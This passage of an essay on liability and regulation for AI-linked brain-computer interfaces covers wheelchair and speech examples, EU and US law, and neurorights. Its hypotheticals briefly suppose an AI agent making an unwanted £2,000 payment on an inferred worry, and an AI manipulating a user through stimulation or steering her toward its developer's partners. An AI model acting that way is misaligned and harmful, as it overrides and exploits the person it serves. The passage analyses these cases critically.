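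A good record would narrow the epistemic gap. If the chair had stored the decoder's odds, the agent's odds, the threshold and the model version, a court could see that her brain signals alone would not have started the chair, and that it would not have started without the update. The record still couldn't show what she wanted, only what the software inferred.

### Words the user did not choose

Speech raises a different problem, because a wrong word can do harm even when the general meaning is right. Suppose the woman wants to complain that a carer left early, but her system tells his employer that he "stole" an hour's pay, and he loses his job.

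Maslen and Rainey (2020) argue in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* that users need more control over the process with a speech BCI than with a robotic arm, where they mainly need to control the goal. A person who wants a drink may not care which path the arm takes to the cup, but a person speaking through a BCI cares which words come out. Designers may therefore have to give up some speed to let users shape their words.

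We can't always check the machine's output against what the user meant to say. Maslen and Rainey point out that people often begin speaking with "hazy intentions". They know that they want to disagree, for example, but not yet in which words. If the user hadn't yet chosen her words, nobody can measure how accurately the machine reproduced them.

They therefore separate ownership of a sentence from responsibility for it. A user owns a sentence if its content represents her well enough, and she is responsible for it if she played a morally relevant part in causing it. These judgements can differ. The woman would disown "stole", but she might still be partly responsible for it if she knew that her system exaggerated and used it for a serious complaint anyway. Bradford Smith could own a reply that Grok wrote almost entirely, because he read it and agreed with it. A court should give weight to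 whether the user could see the words before anyone heard them and how quickly she could take them back. A speech BCI that talks within milliseconds gives her no chance to see the words beforehand.

### Strict liability and insurance

Under strict liability, a party has to pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. Bublitz and colleagues think tort law, which compensates victims, should apply this standard when people use machines that behave unpredictably. But they suggest reconsidering negligence claims over BCIs that restore lost abilities, citing the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. A man who stumbles into someone without being careless usually owes nothing, but if users were strictly liable, the woman would owe £20,000 for much the same accident because she moves with a machine.

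Strict liability for the maker would avoid that unfairness, and it might prevent more accidents. Suppose her chair starts 50 times a day, and one start in 100,000 causes a collision that costs £20,000. The expected cost is £3,650 a year. If a £500 sensor prevented 90% of the collisions, it would save about £3,285 a year and pay for itself within two months. She could perhaps prevent as many by confirming every start, but at 10 seconds each this would take about 50 hours a year. The maker can prevent the accidents far more easily than she can, so the law should give the maker the incentive to do so.

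The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. The passer-by would have to show that the link was defective and that the defect injured him, but not that anyone was careless. The maker can be liable for a defect introduced by an update under its control, and the supplier of a faulty component can also be liable. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, a court can presume that there was a defect or that it caused the harm, as long as the claimant shows that this is likely.

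Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI can't defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). The rule doesn't make anyone strictly liable, and defendants can still dispute who caused the accident or whether they could have foreseen it. Because the rule covers users as well as developers, the woman couldn't blame the agent's autonomy, and neither could the companies.

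These rules work less well for a mistaken payment. Suppose the agent detects that she is worried about a bill and sends £2,000 to a builder whose work she disputes. The EU directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. Her bank might refuse a refund, arguing that she gave the agent permission to make payments. She would probably have to rely on her contract with the maker, so she should check before implantation whether it caps compensation at, say, the price of her subscription.

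Insurance would pay a victim even if the maker went bankrupt. With the sensor fitted, the collisions in the example would cost £365 per user per year, which an insurer could cover for a modest premium if it knew the rate. But 30 users would have only about one collision every two years, so an insurer would need a long time to learn the rate. A government or a group of companies might have to back the first policies. The insurer could pay the passer-by at once and then recover part of the money from the AI supplier if the record showed that the update was to blame.

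Common technical standards would help settle such disputes. Bublitz and colleagues encourage researchers, engineers and doctors to write their own rules for permissible uses and risks, which courts and regulators could refer to. If a standard required a sensor on every chair that an AI can start, the maker in this case would have little defence.

### What existing rules cover

Regulation can require a sensor or a test before anyone gets hurt. The table shows how the main rules, as of the end of 2026, apply to a link.

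| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Does it reach an AI agent? | A non-medical device? | A model updated after approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical-device law | Device makers | Evidence of safety and effectiveness before sale | If the agent is part of the device | Stimulating implants yes, low-risk headsets mostly no | Yes, though the FDA can authorise planned changes in advance |
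| EU Medical Device Regulation | Makers, importers and sellers | Outside assessment of implants before sale | If it is part of the device | Some brain stimulators, but not read-only headsets | Yes, if the change could affect safety or performance |
| EU AI Act: ban on manipulation | Suppliers and professional users of AI | No manipulation that causes significant harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act: high-risk duties, not yet in force | Mainly AI suppliers | Risk controls, records and human oversight | In regulated products and listed uses | In listed uses | Yes, after a substantial change |
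| UNESCO recommendation | Nobody legally; it advises governments | Protection of mental privacy and freedom of thought | In principle | Yes | In principle |
| US state neural-data laws | Companies that handle residents' data | Usually consent or limits on use | Only how it uses the data | Yes | Only if its use of data changes |
| MIND Act, proposed | Federal agencies | A study and guidance | As a subject of the study | As a subject of the study | No |
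| Chile's constitution | The state, and companies through the courts | Protection of brain activity and data from it | Untested | Yes | Untested |
| China's ethics guidelines | Researchers, as advice | Ethics review and informed consent | Within research | Within research | No specific procedure |

### Device approval and updates

An implant like those of Neuralink or Paradromics needs the FDA's approval before a company can sell it in the United States. In the EU, an independent body has to assess it. In both places, regulation depends heavily on the purpose the maker declares. If the company sells the agent as part of its wheelchair system, regulators can examine the two together. If the woman connects an ordinary AI agent herself and commands it through her implant, regulators would probably treat it as just another program on her computer, even if it caused the same collision.

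American law also treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to affect the structure or function of the body. So a company couldn't avoid FDA regulation by selling a brain stimulator to healthy people as an upgrade. The agency mostly doesn't enforce its device rules for low-risk wellness products, such as headsets sold to help people relax. The EU has a list of non-medical products that must follow its medical device rules. The list includes equipment that sends electrical currents or magnetic fields through the skull, but not headsets that only read brain activity.

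Updates are harder for both systems to handle. A maker normally has to go back to the regulator when it changes an approved implant in a way that could affect safety. In the United States, the regulator can also authorise a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes what the maker will change, how it will test each change and what result each change must reach. This suits a decoder because the maker can commit in advance to releasing a retrained version only if it makes no more errors than the old one on a fixed set of recordings.

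It suits a general AI much less well, because the update that started the wheelchair might have passed every test of its language and reasoning. As with consent, a plan could instead specify what the AI must not change. For instance, the plan could let a new model suggest destinations while the old, tested software still decided whether to move. Before letting the new model make that decision, the maker would need to go back to the regulator and get the user's consent again.

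### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI in most parts of life, and its bans have applied since February 2025. One of them prohibits techniques that work below a person's awareness, or are purposely manipulative or deceptive, if they seriously impair her ability to make an informed decision and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the company didn't intend the harm. A recital, a passage that explains how to read the law, says machine-brain interfaces could make such manipulation easier.

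An AI that used a stimulator to reward its user for agreeing to a ruinous contract would very probably break this ban. An AI that nudged her towards its developer's partners, costing her £5 a week, might not, because a court could decide that the harm to her was too small, even if a million other people were losing the same amount. The ban allows lawful medical treatment, so a doctor can still use stimulation to lift a depressed patient's mood with her consent. It does not apply to the wheelchair case, because the agent misread the woman but did not manipulate her.

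The Act's duties for high-risk AI would matter more there. They require suppliers to manage risks, keep automatic records and design systems that people can oversee. A court could use those records to reconstruct the collision. But an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Until then, device rules and the maker's own choices largely determine what the link records about the AI's part in a decision.

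### Neural data in American law

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* (November 2026) that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but only case by case, and that it can't directly regulate medical devices. States have therefore acted on their own. *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (Pluribus News, 2026) counted five states with neural data laws in July 2026: Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont. Delaware's legislature had also passed a bill, which LexisNexis identifies as HB 380, and it was awaiting the governor's decision.

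Colorado's House passed the first state law protecting neural data by 61 votes to 1, and its Senate by 34 to 0, according to Collins (2026), in *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*. But states disagree about what neural data is. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* describes bills that treat it as biometric data, as sensitive consumer data or as something that needs its own law. The choice affects who gets protection. Mondaq's *You Read My Mind* notes that Colorado's law covers biological data, including neural data, that a company uses or intends to use "for identification purposes". A speech decoder uses brain signals to find words, not to identify anybody, so a company could argue that its recordings fall outside the definition.

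Connecticut's rules are stricter. Since 1 July 2026, businesses have needed explicit opt-in consent before collecting neural data, according to KESQ's *With 3 states changing their privacy laws* (2026). The law covers any company that processes sensitive data, however few residents it reaches. Penalties can reach $5,000 per affected consumer, so a company that collected data from 2,000 people without consent could owe up to $10 million.

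Vermont's new privacy act also puts neural data in its most protected category. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) explains that the act covers companies based on how much data they handle, not on their revenue. It takes effect in January 2028, and only the attorney general can enforce it. The state has separately recognised a right to neural privacy in a bill, H.814, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*.

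People often can't sue a company themselves when it misuses their data. Mondaq's *Neural Data Is The Next Frontier In Biometric Privacy* describes an Illinois bill that would add neural data to the state's biometric privacy act, which lets individuals sue. The bill had not become law by August 2026.

California has gone furthest in restricting neural monitoring at work. From January 2027, employers there may not use AI surveillance tools to collect workers' neural data or infer their emotional states, according to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026). This would stop a manager from monitoring a linked employee's concentration. But the law has a safety exception, which an employer might use to justify monitoring tiredness in an office. The penalty is at most $500 per violation.

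None of these laws would have stopped the wheelchair from moving. Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation told Truthout that the laws in Colorado, California and Montana protect the neural data itself and don't regulate the AI that uses it. They could stop the AI supplier from selling data about the woman's reaction to the café to an advertiser, but they couldn't stop it from changing how much weight the model gives to her habits.

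Three Democratic U.S. senators proposed the Management of Individuals' Neural Data (MIND) Act in September 2025. According to Inside Privacy (2025), the bill would require the FTC to study how existing law governs neural data and where new rules are needed, and to report within a year. It would also require a White House office to write guidance for federal agencies that use neurotechnology. The bill itself would impose no new duties on companies. Its text, the U.S. Congress' *S. 2925* (2025), draws attention to companies that combine neurotechnology, AI, wearable devices and digital platforms, which would make the ties between OpenAI and Merge Labs or between Musk's companies an obvious subject for the study. In May 2026, PolicyRisk's *MIND Act of 2025* still listed the bill only as introduced. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it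 before then.

A different federal bill could undo some of the states' work. The SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced in April 2026, would replace state privacy laws with one national standard and would not let individuals sue (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Business groups dislike having to follow some twenty different laws, and their complaint is understandable for a brain-AI link, which travels with its user across state borders. But a single standard is better for the user only if it is at least as strict about neural data as Connecticut's.

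### UNESCO, Chile and China

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology that covers both medical and consumer products. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor workers or to enhance healthy children. Nobody can sue a company for ignoring the recommendation, but it can influence the wording of national laws, and an ethics board in a country without such laws can use it as a checklist.

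Chile's protection has legal force. A 2021 constitutional amendment requires the law to give special protection to brain activity and information derived from it. In the Emotiv case two years later, the Supreme Court ordered the company to erase the former senator's data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the headset, which Emotiv sold as a consumer product. The ruling shows that constitutional protection can apply to a non-medical device made by a foreign company. But the case was about stored recordings, and no Chilean court is known to have ruled on an AI that acts on brain signals or stimulates the brain.

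In 2024, China's science ministry published ethics guidelines for BCI research, drafted by a national ethics committee. They require informed consent and ethics review, give priority to restoring lost abilities, and accept research on enhancement only in moderation and under strict control. They are guidance for researchers and don't settle who pays for an accident. In 2025, seven government departments issued a plan to build up the industry, with technical breakthroughs by 2027 and two or three globally influential companies by 2030. The plan doesn't contradict the guidelines, but officials who have to meet its targets could come under pressure to interpret the guidelines loosely. China also has binding rules for generative AI. Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov criticise these rules for concentrating on security and content control, which does little to protect users from manipulation or changes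 to their identity.

### New neurorights or existing rights

Chile's amendment grew out of a campaign for "neurorights", new human rights for the brain and mind. The Neurorights Foundation's list includes mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to enhancement and protection from bias. Supporters argue that the drafters of existing human rights treaties never imagined a machine that could read or alter brain activity. A specific right signals to legislators and courts that this kind of interference is serious, and a victim wouldn't have to show that she lost money or suffered an injury.

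Opponents reply that people already have the rights they need. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects mental as well as physical integrity. Courts can apply both to new machines, as they applied the right to privacy to telephones. New rights also take years to define, and some are vague. A judge can decide whether a company erased a recording, but would struggle to decide whether an AI violated someone's free will.

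The Emotiv ruling supports both sides. Chile's Supreme Court relied on both the new amendment and the older right to privacy. It might have reached the same result without neurorights, though perhaps not so quickly.

Laws that single out the brain may also miss other sources of the same information. Montana protected neural data by amending its law on genetic privacy, and the new text classifies pupil size, movement and breathing rate as "nonneural information". But an AI could estimate a person's mood from her breathing and eyes, and a technology-neutral right to privacy would cover those estimates too. California's workplace law avoids part of this problem because it bans inferring emotions as well as collecting neural data.

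A middle position is to develop an existing right in more detail. At a hearing in Germany, Philipp Kellmeyer of the University of Mannheim argued for treating mental integrity as a protected interest of its own, according to heise online's *Brain-Computer Interface*. He and other researchers, including Christoph Bublitz, have also called for a moratorium on non-medical brain implants until scientists sufficiently understand how they affect the mind. A moratorium would protect healthy people from an experiment they don't need. But it isn't obvious when scientists would understand enough to end it, and they would have to learn about long-term effects mainly from patients, whose experience may differ from that of healthy people.

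A right to mental integrity would help the linked woman if she could use it to see the stimulator's records, stop the AI from timing its offers to her moods and get compensation without proving a financial loss. Legislators could attach those powers to a new right or an old one, and which they choose matters less to her than having the powers.

### Language models between the brain and the service

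Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov want to regulate the step that most of these laws leave out, in which a language model interprets the brain signals. As in a speech decoder, the model fills in what the signals leave open, and its fluent output may sound more certain than the person's thoughts were. In one of their examples, a signal linked to frustration could mean that the user needs help, wants to change tasks or is physically uncomfortable.

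They propose three principles. The first, semantic transparency, would require the system to label what the AI contributed and show which information led to its interpretation. The second would require the user's continuing consent to the recording, the methods of interpretation and the personal information those methods use. The third would require that the user be able to tell her own input from the AI's proposal, edit or veto anything the AI produces, and switch to a basic mode without the language model.

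Under the first principle, the wheelchair might show a message such as "Going to the café because you looked at it and you usually eat there at one". The woman could have seen the mistake at once if the chair had waited for her to read the message. But a language model's explanation of its own output doesn't always give the real reason for it, so the message should come from the recorded inputs and weights where possible. The third principle would have prevented the collision only if she had had time to use her veto.

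To enforce the principles, Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov suggest supervised trials in which ethicists and psychologists study the long-term effects on users. They would also require a certificate for any language model that interprets neural data, after an audit for bias as well as accuracy. An auditor might find, for example, that a model labels strong emotion as a sign of illness more often in one group of users than in another. Such an audit would be useful because a model can pass an ordinary language test and still misinterpret people's states of mind.

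Certification could fall behind model releases. If it took six months and the developer released a new model every two, the certified model would always be about three versions old. Some users would accept that for safety, but others would connect the newest model themselves. Regulators could keep the delay short by approving a fixed set of tests, letting independent laboratories run them on each new version, and requiring a full audit only when the model gets new powers.

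The last proposal is to recognise what the model infers from brain signals as a new legal class of data. The law would then have to settle who owns an inference, whether a court may use it as evidence and who is responsible if it is wrong. Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov overstate how far the EU's data protection law falls short here. They argue that it can't deal with these inferences because it treats data as fixed, while a language model keeps producing new interpretations. But European courts have held that opinions and assessments about an identifiable person can be personal data, so "she wants to go to the café" probably already counts. She could ask to see it and have it corrected, but the chair would already have moved, so there would still need to be a rule about when the AI may act on an inference.

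The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has tested it on a working link. It also leaves compensation unresolved. In medicine, an expert usually checks an AI's suggestion and takes responsibility for the decision, but Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov accept that no expert could approve every output of a language model connected to someone's brain. They would require developers to explain the model's inferences and operators to check them critically. If the woman herself is the operator, she should only have to check what she can with the time and signal she has. Otherwise, a rule meant to protect her control would give the maker another reason to blame her for the accident.
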